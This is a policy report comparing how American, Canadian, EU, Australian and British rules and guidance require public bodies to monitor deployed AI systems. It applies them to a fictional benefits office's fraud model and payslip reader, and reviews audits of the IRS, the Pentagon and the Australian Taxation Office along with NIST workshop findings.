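If the fictional office did only the minimum each rule allows, caseworkers would open the 600 flagged claims and an analyst would watch the inputs for drift. About 100 fraudulent claims a month would still go unnoticed among the 9,400 that weren't flagged.

In the United States, a lawyer could argue that this is not enough, because missed fraud affects the system's performance, which agencies must test. OMB's account of AI risks also includes cases where a system "silently declines to take an action", as a fraud model does when it lets a fraudulent claim through. But that passage explains how to think about risk and does not require agencies to draw a sample. The office could probably say that it had reviewed flagged cases and watched for changes, and that checking the rest was not feasible.

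The Canadian wording supports the lawyer better. The system's outcomes include the claims it let through, and paying someone who is not entitled conflicts with the programme's legislation. An office that never examines the claims it let through can hardly verify that it complies. Still, the directive does not mention random samples, and a department might claim to verify compliance by checking that the software applies the right rules.

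The EU Act helps least with missed fraud, because it is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and missed fraud mainly costs the government money. The office would have to check unflagged claims if the supplier's instructions required it, but a supplier has little reason to recommend an expensive test that might make its product look bad.

The EU rules matter more when hidden errors hurt claimants. If the payslip reader mistakes the cleaner's weekly pay for monthly pay, the office may pay her too much and later demand the money back. Checking a sample of figures that caseworkers had already confirmed would reveal such errors. Article 26 might require this check if the system is high-risk, though this again depends heavily on the instructions.

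None of the monitoring clauses requires the office to look for eligible people who have stopped applying. The phrase "unintentional outcomes" in the Canadian directive comes closest, since delays caused by the model discouraged these people from applying. But an official could just as easily read the phrase as covering only decisions the system helped to make.

### Does "where feasible" empty the duty?

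There is a good case for general wording. American agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, including detecting invasive bullfrogs, assessing veterans' risk of suicide and answering questions from staff. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB could not write a separate policy for each use and its technology office could not supervise them all. Agencies have doctors, benefits lawyers and biologists who know what a serious error looks like in their field.

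A fixed sampling rule would also not work for every programme. An office with 100,000 claims could reasonably check 1,000 unflagged cases a year, but a programme with 300 could not. Correct answers are also much harder to obtain in some settings than in others. The benefits office can ask an employer for payslips, but a hospital cannot wait to see which patients rated low-risk will harm themselves. It has to offer help when it has reason for concern, and that help changes the outcome it wanted to measure.

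The agency decides for itself whether testing is feasible, and M-25-21 does not require it to record its reasons. If it decides that testing is not feasible, it can argue that the requirement never applied and that it needs no waiver. A waiver requires a written assessment, a report to OMB and normally a public summary, so an agency that wants to avoid attention would naturally call testing infeasible rather than seek a waiver.

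Friedler and Selbst make a similar criticism of the duty to implement "appropriate mitigations", which they think allows officials to claim they have done enough while resisting any real change. Another complaint is that agencies don't know what good practice is. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that OMB's guidance was unclear on how to evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). The GAO's report was about privacy, but someone who doesn't know how to evaluate a system is also more likely to decide that evaluation is not feasible.

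The excuse would be weak for the benefits office. If checking one unflagged claim takes two hours, checking a yearly sample of 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, slightly more than one of its forty caseworkers works in a year. A small agency with a rarely used system might in good faith reach a different answer.

M-24-10 combined flexible wording with a firm minimum. It let agencies choose their methods but required them to review high-stakes systems at least once a year, with new tests and someone independent involved. OMB could restore that minimum and add one sentence requiring agencies to publish how they check the cases a system did not flag, or explain why they don't. The hospital and the benefits office would give very different answers, and outsiders could judge whether each was reasonable.

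## What does operating and maintenance guidance tell staff to do?

Guidance for the people who run AI systems covers more than the binding rules do. It tells staff to watch for errors, drift and unintended consequences, and sometimes to check whether human reviewers are doing their job well. But it rarely specifies how often to check or how many errors are too many, and it gives staff little help in responding to people already harmed by a faulty system.

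The Australian Government's AI technical standard is a good place to start, because 18 of its criteria concern the monitoring of a deployed system.

### Does an Australian agency have to follow the standard?

The standard has 42 statements, divided into 148 criteria. The Digital Transformation Agency marks each criterion as required or recommended and adds explanatory notes, which are generally not mandatory.

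An agency must satisfy every "required" criterion to meet the standard. The government's AI policy strongly recommends adopting the standard but doesn't require it, according to ACS (2025), the professional association for Australia's technology workers.

The policy itself is binding. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect in its current version on 15 December 2025 and applies, with some exceptions, to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are mostly federal departments and agencies. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, they must have a way to manage AI incidents, and ACS reports that they must review high-risk uses every year. If the fictional benefits office were an Australian department and its fraud model counted as high-risk, it would need an incident process and a yearly review. It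 could still decide not to adopt the criteria on error rates, but some of the required criteria are based on legislation, which it would have to obey either way.

The standard covers AI that supports administrative decisions, whether the agency built the system or bought it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* excludes "automated decision-making" and processes that a human could repeat. The boundary isn't entirely clear, but the standard probably wouldn't cover a fixed-rule system like Robodebt, though an agency may still apply it to one. Canada's directive explicitly includes fixed rules.

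### Compulsory monitoring, optional alarms

The criteria on monitoring belong to three statements:

| Statement | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Reports, alerts, monitoring tools, and using the results to improve the system | Recommended |
| 38 | Periodic tests, and monitoring of performance, drift, safety, reliability, human-machine collaboration, unintended consequences, costs and more | Required |
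| 39 | Handling incidents, correcting their causes and preventing new ones | Required |

An agency that adopts the standard must monitor performance, but it only "should" decide which results will trigger an alert and who will receive it. The benefits office could record that the share of correct fraud flags had fallen from 33 to 27 percent without having decided when someone should act. However, criterion 128 requires "a clear framework to manage any issues", and a strict auditor could argue that a framework without thresholds isn't clear.

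The standard also recommends a decision matrix that shows which part of a system to update after a given finding. In the benefits office, a new payslip layout would require updating the payslip reader, and a new law on partners' earnings would require updating the fraud model. Without a matrix, staff might respond to the payslip reader's errors by retraining the fraud model, which would then learn from the wrong earnings figures.

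### When, why and how to intervene

Criterion 129 requires agencies to monitor a system as its operating procedures specify. Its explanatory note reads: "Ensure the operators understand when, why, and how to intervene." This is the clearest sentence in the three statements about what a person needs to know, but it is probably not mandatory because it is a note.

The benefits office could turn this guidance into a procedure for the payslip reader. In a normal month, caseworkers correct about five cases where the reader misread a weekly payslip as monthly.

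- **When:** caseworkers correct more than 12 such payslips in a month.
- **Why:** if the reader still works as before, chance alone would produce that many corrections only about once in 500 months.
- **How:** the team leader switches off automatic entry, caseworkers type in the figures from weekly payslips, and the system owner calls the supplier.

Knowing the reason for a procedure helps staff handle cases it did not foresee. If caseworkers correct only 11 payslips, one below the threshold of 12, but all 11 come from one employer, an operator who knows only the threshold will do nothing, while one who understands the reason for it may suspect that the payslip reader can't handle that employer's layout.

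### Drift and error rates

Criterion 130 reads in full, "Monitor performance and AI drift as per pre-defined metrics." Agencies choose those metrics while designing the system, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure later, but the measure they chose may turn out to be a poor one. If the office had chosen the population stability index with its customary limits, it would have satisfied Criterion 130 but received no alert when the number of claimants with several employers grew by half. The standard recommends, but does not require, that agencies re-evaluate their metrics and check that they are correct.

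Criterion 133 covers "reliability metrics and mechanisms". Its notes list error rates alongside fault detection, recovery, redundancy and failover (switching to a backup when something breaks). An IT engineer may well take "error rate" here to mean the share of requests that crash or time out. By that measure, a payslip reader that returned the figure 400 for every payslip would have an error rate of zero. The office therefore has to write down which kind of error it means, and preferably report both.

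Neither criterion mentions random audit samples or cases the system did not flag. An office could monitor its flagged claims carefully, report that it meets both criteria, and still not know how many frauds the model misses.

### Checking whether oversight works

Under Criterion 134, agencies must monitor how people and the system work together. The notes in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* include "assessing the effectiveness of the human oversight and control measures". They also suggest that surveys may be cheap, but interviews and watching people use the system could reveal more.

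An observer might well discover that caseworkers confirm figures without opening the payslips, but she couldn't tell in an afternoon what share of wrong figures they catch. The office could measure that share by planting known errors in the queue. This would be a sensible way to satisfy the criterion, although it isn't in the notes.

The notes also tell agencies to look for "friction points" in the usage data. Opening a payslip takes time, so it will look like friction. But if the office removes that step to make the work smoother, caseworkers will process more payslips and catch fewer mistakes.

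### Looking for unintended consequences

Criterion 135 requires agencies to monitor for unintended consequences. Its notes suggest several channels for reporting problems or contesting outcomes, possibly including anonymous ones. They also suggest looking for recurring harms, checking whether some groups don't use the system, and "tracing how the outputs of the AI system are used". Each method finds problems that the others miss. For instance, a complaint form won't reveal that a wrong date in a summary has ended up in an appeal file unless the claimant notices it.

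The criterion states only an aim, though, and all the instructions are in the notes. An agency whose only method is a feedback form could claim to have met it. The benefits office would do better to set itself a definite quarterly task, such as having an analyst trace 50 summaries and compare the number of claims in each district with a survey estimate of how many people are eligible.

### Tools for questioning an output

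Criterion 89 is easy to miss because it is in the part of the standard on training a model. It requires "interface tools and feedback channels for machines and humans". The note in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 25* adds that this involves suitable tools "for human interrogation and oversight".

The note doesn't describe such a tool. For the fraud model, the tool could let a caseworker correct a claimant's earnings and see whether the score changes. An analyst needs a different tool that lists every figure a given version of the software produced. Without it, the office may learn that a version was faulty and still be unable to find the people affected. An agency that buys its system has to ask for these functions in the contract, because adding them later may be expensive or impossible.

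The same statement requires version control, and its notes advise agencies to keep earlier models available so that they can go back to one.

### The British guidance

The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* tells police forces in England and Wales to test a tool periodically after adopting it, so that they can "see if any unwanted patterns or biases have crept into how it operates". It advises them to appoint a product manager who watches for drift and keeps track of known weaknesses. Forces should also set thresholds that, if breached, lead to human review, retesting, retraining and a new referral to the force's ethics committee. They should retest regularly even if no threshold has been breached, and watch for changes that a supplier makes.

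The Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is broader and vaguer. Its fourth principle, on human control, calls for regular checks of the live tool and "systems in place that allow users to report issues and prompt a human review". The fifth principle tells teams to arrange day-to-day maintenance and have a process for catching drift, bias and invented facts.

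The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, asks for "a feedback loop where users and operators can identify issues" and send them to the developers. It also tells teams to regularly review whether a project is having unintended consequences. For a system that flags fraudulent claims, it suggests that equal error rates between groups may be the best definition of fairness, which is more specific than most such guidance.

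The framework also explains why an average can hide a problem, using the example of a chatbot with 95 percent positive feedback. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, 80 of them with screen readers, and 50 people are dissatisfied. If 40 of those 50 use screen readers, half of all screen reader users are dissatisfied, compared with about 1 percent of everyone else.

The newest British text is the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the UK Government published in September 2026. It is mostly questions for a project team and a list of possible responses to risks. One response is to set alerts for when a live system performs differently from how it did in tests. Another is to train users so that they can "detect errors and incidents".

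Another, much less helpful response to poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and are responsible for verifying them. The toolkit accurately classes this as "transference" of the risk, since it does nothing to reduce the number of errors. A notice that makes a caseworker responsible for mistakes won't help her catch more of them if she has 94 seconds per payslip. The toolkit does say that not every option suits every situation, and an agency should probably leave this one out unless it also gives users the time and training to check the outputs.

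### The American defence checklist

Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit* is an online checklist for responsible AI (RAI) in US Defense Department projects. Under its seventh step, which covers systems in use, teams should monitor drift, changes in how people use the system, and "human degradation/deskilling, error, and misuse". Few other texts cover whether a system is making people worse at their work. To check for this, the benefits office could give caseworkers ten payslips a year to read unaided and compare the results over time.

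The checklist continues: "Confirm that unintended consequences can be detected and avoided through these procedures." No team can fully confirm this, because it can't list every unintended consequence, but it can test the procedures with a drill. The benefits office could run a deliberately faulty version of the payslip reader on copies of old files, without telling the analyst, and measure how long the analyst takes to notice.

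### The guidance compared on six points

The texts contain both instructions, such as "appoint a product manager", and aims, such as "monitor for unintended consequences". An instruction names an action, so an outsider can later check whether someone took it. The difference matters most for how often staff monitor the system and who does it.

| Text | Measures named | How often | Who is responsible |
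|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency, Statements 37 to 39 | Error rates; drift and performance on metrics the agency chooses | "Periodically" | Operators, with no named role |
| Government Digital Service, Principles 4 and 5 | Drift, bias and invented facts, without a method | "Regular checks" | No named role |
| UK Government, ethics framework, on accountability and fairness | Error rates by group; feedback by group | "Regularly" | A senior owner for the project, and an owner for the AI's outputs |
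| UK Government, risk toolkit | Gap between live results and earlier tests | Continuously, with new risk assessments "as required" | An AI governance officer leads the risk team |
| College of Policing | Drift; thresholds the force chooses | Regular intervals, in proportion to risk | A product manager |
| Tradewind AI, step 7 | Drift, deskilling, misuse, harms | Continuously, with impact assessments on a regular schedule | No named role |

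None of these passages gives an interval in days or months. The College of Policing's principle of proportion is reasonable, and an agency can apply it by working out how much harm could build up between two checks. The faulty payslip reader could produce up to 300 wrong figures between quarterly tests, but only three or four between nightly ones.

A named role helps only if the person in it has some power. The ethics framework says accountable people need both technical knowledge and the authority to make changes. A product manager lacks that authority if she can see that a threshold has been breached but has to wait three weeks for a committee to let her switch the system off.

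| Text | What triggers action | Route for affected people | Check on human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency, Statements 37 to 39 | Alert thresholds, recommended only | Channels to report problems or contest outcomes | Assess whether oversight works, by interviews or observation |
| Government Digital Service, Principles 4 and 5 | A report from a user | Users can report issues | No specific check |
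| UK Government, ethics framework, on accountability and fairness | Bias, once a team identifies it | Contest a result and ask for review or correction | Names who oversees, without testing how well |
| UK Government, risk toolkit | Results outside the limits, or anomalies | Asks teams whether redress exists and is accessible | Asks whether reviewers have the expertise and information they need |
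| College of Policing | A breached threshold | Complaints from inside and outside the force | Force policy sets the level of oversight, without testing it |
| Tradewind AI, step 7 | Unintended behaviour | Engagement with "stakeholders" | Monitor deskilling and human error |

The word "users" in the Playbook's fourth principle can leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Caseworkers use the payslip reader, but the cleaner whose wages it misreads never sees it. A "report a problem" button inside the software would therefore satisfy the principle's wording without helping her. The Australian standard and the ethics framework are better on this point because, under both, agencies should let people contest outcomes.

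The last column contains no instruction to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An agency could follow all six texts closely and still believe that its caseworkers catch nearly every error when they catch a quarter. It would have to get the idea of planting errors to test them from another source, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor's report on human oversight.

### What should happen after someone finds an error?

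Once staff have confirmed an error, they need to judge how serious it is, stop it from spreading, find and correct the decisions it has affected, tell the people concerned and record what they learned. The guidance covers stopping the error much better than it covers helping the people affected.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 39* requires agencies to give every incident a severity level and deal with it promptly. The standard defines an AI incident as an event that leads to certain harms, such as injury, damage to property, a violation of human rights or a significant breach of the law. An error in reading payslips might qualify only if it affected, say, a hundred of them. The definition also leaves out near misses, such as a faulty version that a nightly test catches before anyone's payment changes. Tradewind AI's checklist calls for defence teams to report near misses too,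 which is better because staff can learn of the same fault without a claimant being hurt.

The British risk toolkit has a scale that could help staff judge severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but it doesn't suit the benefits office very well. A delay of more than 24 hours in getting a service scores 5, so every payment that the fraud model holds for six weeks counts as catastrophic. So does a rise in complaints of more than 8 percent, which the office would reach by going from 60 complaints a month to 65. If nearly everything scores 5, staff can't tell which problem to fix first. The office would need a scale based on how many people lost money and for how long.

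**Pausing or rolling back.** The Digital Transformation Agency recommends automatic rollback to the last stable version for critical failures defined in advance. For other failures, a person has to decide whether to roll back. The British toolkit suggests procedures for bypassing or switching off the system, with a backup ready. The College of Policing says forces should work out beforehand how stopping one system would affect others.

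If the benefits office switches off the payslip reader, the fraud model no longer gets its earnings figures. Caseworkers could type them in, but they don't have time to read all 10,000 payslips. A workable backup might cover only the 1,000 weekly payslips, which would take about 83 hours.

Going back to an older version can also bring back old mistakes. Suppose the supplier's September update changed how the software reads payslips and added the new rule on partners' earnings. If the office restores the August version, the software reads weekly payslips correctly more often, but it applies an outdated law to couples. Suppliers can avoid this by releasing the two changes separately.

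The Australian standard requires updates to be rolled out gradually, which limits the damage from a bad one. But a small trial is also less likely to reveal a fault. If the new payslip reader had handled only a tenth of the payslips in September, it would have misread about 10 weekly ones instead of 100. Caseworkers would have corrected two or three of those, too few to draw attention. The office would learn more by running the old and new versions on the same payslips and checking where their readings differ.

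**Finding past cases.** Statement 39 calls for root cause analysis, corrective action and detailed logs, but it doesn't mention decisions that the system has already affected. An agency could repair the software, close the incident and leave the wrong payments uncorrected. The British risk toolkit does raise the subject, with a question about whether teams have "defined procedures for remediating any harm or wrong". The ethics framework lets people ask for a review or a correction, but this helps only those who know that something went wrong. Case-by-case correction of this kind achieved little in Robodebt.

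The privacy section of the UK Government's ethics framework tells teams to plan how they will inform people about a data breach and what support they will offer. The accountability section has no matching instruction for people who received a wrong decision. So the cleaner might get a letter if someone stole her payslip, but not if the office misread it. An agency could close this gap by using its data breach procedure as a model for handling wrong decisions.

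The Australian standard tells agencies to keep records that help with longer-term problems. Defence teams in the United States should add their lessons to a shared repository for other defence projects to use. In the UK, the Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep and share a central log of AI risks. If three departments use the same payslip reader and a bad update affects one of them, its log entry could help the other two avoid the same problem.

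Tradewind AI's checklist also tells teams to decide in advance under what conditions they will retire a system. The benefits office might decide to replace the payslip reader after three faulty updates in a year. Teams can agree on such a limit more easily before anyone has to defend the purchase.

### A complete maintenance entry for a faulty update

Suppose the supplier installs version 4.2 of the payslip reader on 1 September. On 30 September, an analyst sees that caseworkers corrected 25 weekly payslips that month instead of the usual five. The supplier restores version 4.1 that evening, but 75 other figures are still wrong and the office doesn't know about them yet.

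To find them, the office runs version 4.1 on all 10,000 payslips from September. The two versions disagree on 90. Staff check those by hand, which takes seven and a half hours at five minutes each. Version 4.2 was wrong on 85 of them, and if caseworkers have already corrected a quarter of those, about 64 wrong figures remain. Version 4.2 was right on the other five, so the office would create new errors if it replaced every figure with version 4.1's result.

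Comparing the two versions can't reveal the 15 payslips that both misread, about 11 of which nobody has corrected. The office can find some of these by checking all payslips from employers that appear among the confirmed errors. It also needs to check a random sample of the rest, because other mistakes may come from different employers.

The wrong figures made claimants look poorer than they were, so the office has probably paid some of them too much. Whether they must pay it back depends on benefits law. But a person should check each amount against the payslip before the office asks anyone for money, and the letter should say clearly that the office made the mistake. The fraud model used the same figures, so staff also have to review any payments it held because of them, and in this example they find eight.

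A full entry in the maintenance log could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the office records | Closest Australian or British guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Supplier replaced version 4.1 with 4.2 on 1 September, without notice | Criteria 90 and 118, on tracking versions and recording the reason for an update |
| Sign of trouble | 25 corrections of weekly payslips, against a usual 5 and an alarm level of more than 12 | Criterion 125, on alerts (recommended) |
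| Severity | High, because payments were wrong; the system owner decided on 30 September | Criterion 140 |
| Immediate step | Supplier restored version 4.1 the same evening | Criterion 123 (recommended) |
| Cause | Version 4.2 takes weekly pay for monthly pay on some layouts | Criterion 141 |
| Past cases | Staff compared 10,000 figures, checked 90 payslips and found 64 figures still wrong | No specific instruction in Statement 39 |
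| Correction | Staff corrected 64 figures and released 8 held payments by 9 October | The risk toolkit's question about remedying harm |
| Notice | The office wrote to all 64 claimants and explained how to appeal | No specific instruction in Statement 39 |
| Prevention | The nightly test now includes more weekly payslips; the next contract will require notice of updates | Criterion 141 |
| Remaining doubt | About 11 errors may remain; a named analyst will report on a random sample by 30 November | No specific instruction in Statement 39 |

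A busy office is more likely to skip the row on remaining doubt than any other, because by 9 October the software works again and the letters have gone out. But if the office closes the entry then, it will have no reason to look for the last 11 claimants, who may first hear of the mistake when someone demands the money back.

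## Do public bodies monitor as the guidance says, and what prevents it?

Recent audits in the United States and Australia found undocumented checks, inconsistent service statistics and, at one tax office, new models with no evidence of monitoring. Most of the auditors examined records or questioned officials. They rarely measured how often a system was wrong, so their findings are better evidence of whether an agency could see its errors than of how many it made.

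### Five systems at the US tax agency

In 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined five deployed, high-impact AI systems that help the tax agency decide which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov reports that two had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three, but under guidance older than M-25-21, the White House memorandum that now covers them.

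Four of the five also had no records of data-quality tests. The fifth had records of its testing, validation, oversight and later changes, so some staff at the IRS knew how to document this work properly.

These findings show that records are missing, not that monitoring failed. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data for all the systems and judged it fit for use. They may have checked it well, but missing records make later checks harder. If an analyst at the fictional benefits office tests the payslip reader in March and doesn't note which payslips she used, her successor can't repeat the test in October to see whether anything has changed.

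The IRS had a particular reason to be careful. All five systems draw on a data warehouse, and according to the warehouse's internal web page, staff should not rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. It says it has had a standard process for checking data quality since 13 July and will finish the impact assessments by November 2026. That is seven months after the deadline for federal agencies to meet the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. Neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop reports that the IRS suspended any of the five systems.

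### Chat statistics that did not add up

Another TIGTA audit came closer to testing the monitoring itself. It examined IRS chat services for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The IRS first tried live chat with staff in 2017 and later added an automated chatbot. According to MeriTalk, TIGTA concluded in June 2026 that managers had expanded these services without reliable performance measures or controls on the data.

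FedScoop reported that the statistics for 2023 and 2024 showed 613,056 live chats but 635,684 codes for how chats were resolved. Either some chats went uncounted or some received more than one code. Because of this gap, nobody could safely use the codes to work out what share of chats had solved the taxpayer's problem, though a difference of under 4 percent might not matter much for a yearly total.

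IRS technicians suspected that other miscalculations arose because staff forgot to exit their chats, which the software closes after four hours. If 1,000 chats each take ten minutes, but staff leave 50 of them open and the software records those at four hours, the average rises from 10 to 21.5 minutes. A manager may then conclude that chats are taking twice as long.

TIGTA (2026) also reviewed the chatbot's answers and found 29 responses that gave too little information, and 44 keywords and questions that the chatbot didn't recognise. IRS managers began to correct these problems after TIGTA pointed them out. The chatbot matches keywords, so it may be too simple to count as AI under the White House definition. It is still a useful example because the service had been running for years and anyone could have found the gaps by typing in the right questions.

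### Ten systems at the Defense Department

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI system. The systems' uses include identifying targets on the battlefield and processing surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

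EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three said they didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, compared with the seven who said outputs would be monitored.

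"Don't know" is weaker evidence of a gap in monitoring than "no" would be, because some of the projects were at an early stage and another office may have been responsible for it. The seven positive answers are also limited evidence, since they describe what people expected to happen. GAO warned that its ten selected cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher.

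A project team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system is unlikely to build the logs a monitor would need.

### The Australian Taxation Office

The clearest finding of absent monitoring is in the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) report *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). In May 2024 the tax office had 43 of its own models in use. It had built and deployed 14 of them since July 2023, and the auditors found "no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring and reporting" for those 14, as quoted in Accountants Daily's *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI*.

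This finding, too, is about a lack of evidence of monitoring, and the newest of the 14 models may have been in use for only a few weeks. But the tax office also had no policies or procedures for monitoring the models it built, so it's hard to believe that staff were carefully monitoring all 14 without recording it.

The auditors found better monitoring in some older work, with examples for the models that deal with work-related expenses. But the reports left out baselines, so readers could not tell what difference the models had made.

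ANAO also found that 74 percent of the models in use, or about 32, had no completed data ethics assessment. The ATO (2025) agreed to all seven recommendations. The government published its AI technical standard later that year, so the ATO had not ignored the standard's monitoring criteria.

The number of Australian public bodies that reported using AI rose from 36 to 56 in one year, according to *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies* (Haddon, 2026). The tax office is one of them, and it probably has more data specialists than most.

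### Systems missing from the list

An agency can't monitor a system it has lost track of. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* describes a December 2023 GAO report on the lists of AI uses that 20 American agencies had submitted to the White House budget office. Only five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions. Officials at Veterans Affairs said that none of the life-cycle stages on the official form matched their systems and that the form had no "other" option.

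Better instructions helped the Department of Energy produce a more accurate list the following year. The IRS's inventory still had gaps in 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in the IRS inventory as of June 2025. According to a GAO blog post about the report, the IRS had not stated how AI was supposed to benefit the agency in more than a quarter of these uses. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a system is providing the intended benefit. The inventory also left out several tools that officials said they were using to help build criminal cases.

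### What practitioners told NIST

Audits show what is missing better than they show why. The fullest account of the reasons is NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts, and 157 members of a NIST consortium, respectively. NIST says the participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government.

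Alongside the workshops, Rao and colleagues searched for papers that described monitoring of a real system or improved the methods for it. They started with 23 papers and reached 87 by following references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and the extracts from the papers by topic. The team had also asked three language models to group the abstracts for a first draft of the topics, which it revised after participants commented.

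This produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the fictional benefits office:

| Category | Question | What the office might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of fraud flags that investigators confirm |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How long the payslip reader is out of action |
| Human factors | How do people and the system work together, and are the outputs good? | How often caseworkers open a payslip before confirming a figure |
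| Security | Can someone attack or misuse the system? | Attempts to fool the reader with altered payslips |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Whether staff still keep logs for as long as the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects does it have? | Eligible people who no longer apply |

Most of the audit findings concern compliance, but relatively few of the workshop statements did. An agency could satisfy its auditors by completing every impact assessment and still be unable to answer the questions in the other five rows.

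#### The obstacles they described

Participants repeatedly complained that they had no trusted standards to follow. They often didn't know what to monitor, which tools anyone had vetted, or what to do once they found an anomaly. Some of this is unavoidable, because the right measure depends on what the system is used for. For example, the share of frauds missed makes sense for a fraud model but is meaningless for a tool that summarises letters. One participant said that when every team defines its own measures, an organisation can't build a shared platform to collect them.

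They also lacked correct answers to compare outputs with, and their logs were split across parts of a system. The first problem gets worse when harms take months to appear, because someone has to follow the same cases for that long. The second gets worse when several AI agents work together, because delays between them make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at one moment.

Organisations share information poorly. A model's developer may not know how agencies use it, and an agency may not know what its supplier does with its data. Participants weren't sure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Privacy law or a wish to protect trade secrets can stop a company from sharing logs. Some information never reaches the employer. For example, if a caseworker summarises a claimant's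 letter with a chatbot on her personal account, the benefits office has no log of it.

Participants often mentioned time and money as obstacles. Checking long tasks by AI agents is expensive, as is anything that needs human involvement. Suppliers add features faster than agencies can work out how to monitor them. One participant said an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. The supplier may have replaced the model by then.

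There were also too few people with the right skills. A participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could have both blind spots and too much confidence. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't know that input statistics don't show a change in the law will trust a dashboard that shows no alerts.

Finally, participants thought there was too little research on how people and systems affect each other. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which focused more on security. Participants wanted to know how users change their behaviour over time, as the fictional caseworkers did when they stopped phoning employers. Pop-up surveys are the usual way to ask users, but one participant said they get ignored or get answers only from unhappy people.

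Rao and colleagues also report a concern about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. The payslip software counts clicks automatically, so the benefits office will have good figures on clicks but none on missed fraud unless it pays someone to check the files.

#### How far to trust workshop evidence

The workshops show what informed people worry about, but not how many agencies have each problem. The organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops and asked everyone about gaps and barriers, so they were bound to hear about some. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes that are only nearly word for word. Because the quotations are anonymous, a reader can't tell whether a complaint about cost came from a benefits official or from a company that sells monitoring tools. The attendance is also uncertain, since NIST gives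 a total of over 250 but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

The report also focuses on generative AI. Many of its points apply to a fraud model, but some of the hardest problems it covers, such as judging free text, don't.

Survey answers about monitoring can be ambiguous, and one question from the workshops was "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The seven Defense Department respondents who said yes to continuous monitoring may have meant anything from a live alarm to a review every few months.

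### New rules, vague guidance or low priority?

The rules are recent. M-25-21 dates from April 2025, and the IRS put its own AI policy in place in February 2026, two months before the deadline. In July, IRS managers said they were still waiting for Treasury Department guidance on how to implement it. An official could reasonably hesitate to write an impact assessment that might need rewriting once the guidance arrived.

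But this explains only part of what TIGTA found. The earlier White House memorandum, M-24-10, already required impact assessments in 2024. The IRS assessed three of the five systems under older guidance, and has used AI to classify tax returns since 2017. The Defense Department had even more time, because its responsible AI principles, which encourage monitoring, date from 2021.

Vague guidance is a better explanation at the Defense Department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the principles are in a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction. Four of the ten respondents said no requirements for their system matched the principles. GAO also says the department may struggle to resolve inconsistent interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

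IRS managers gave a simpler reason. They agreed that standard documentation would help but, in TIGTA's words, "they did not prioritize" it. They had a standard process for data quality in place by 13 July, before TIGTA published its report, which supports their explanation because it suggests they could have had one earlier. Only another audit will show whether staff follow the process.

### Money and staff

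A lack of money alone can't explain missing notes on work that people had already done, because writing up a data check costs very little compared with what the IRS spends on AI. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that the two IRS units most involved in AI spent more than $58 million on it in the 2025 fiscal year.

Staff shortages are more serious. The IRS shrank from about 103,000 employees to 77,000 between January and May 2025, and its research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. GAO warned that the agency might no longer have enough people to oversee individual systems.

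The cuts could also leave the IRS with less data for checking its models. When the IRS audits a tax return that a model has flagged, it learns whether the flag was right, so audits are the obvious source of that data. IRS officials told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would carry out fewer audits and so collect less data for training models, FedScoop reports. One official said the agency might shelve a model for choosing returns to audit because it might have nobody left to audit them.

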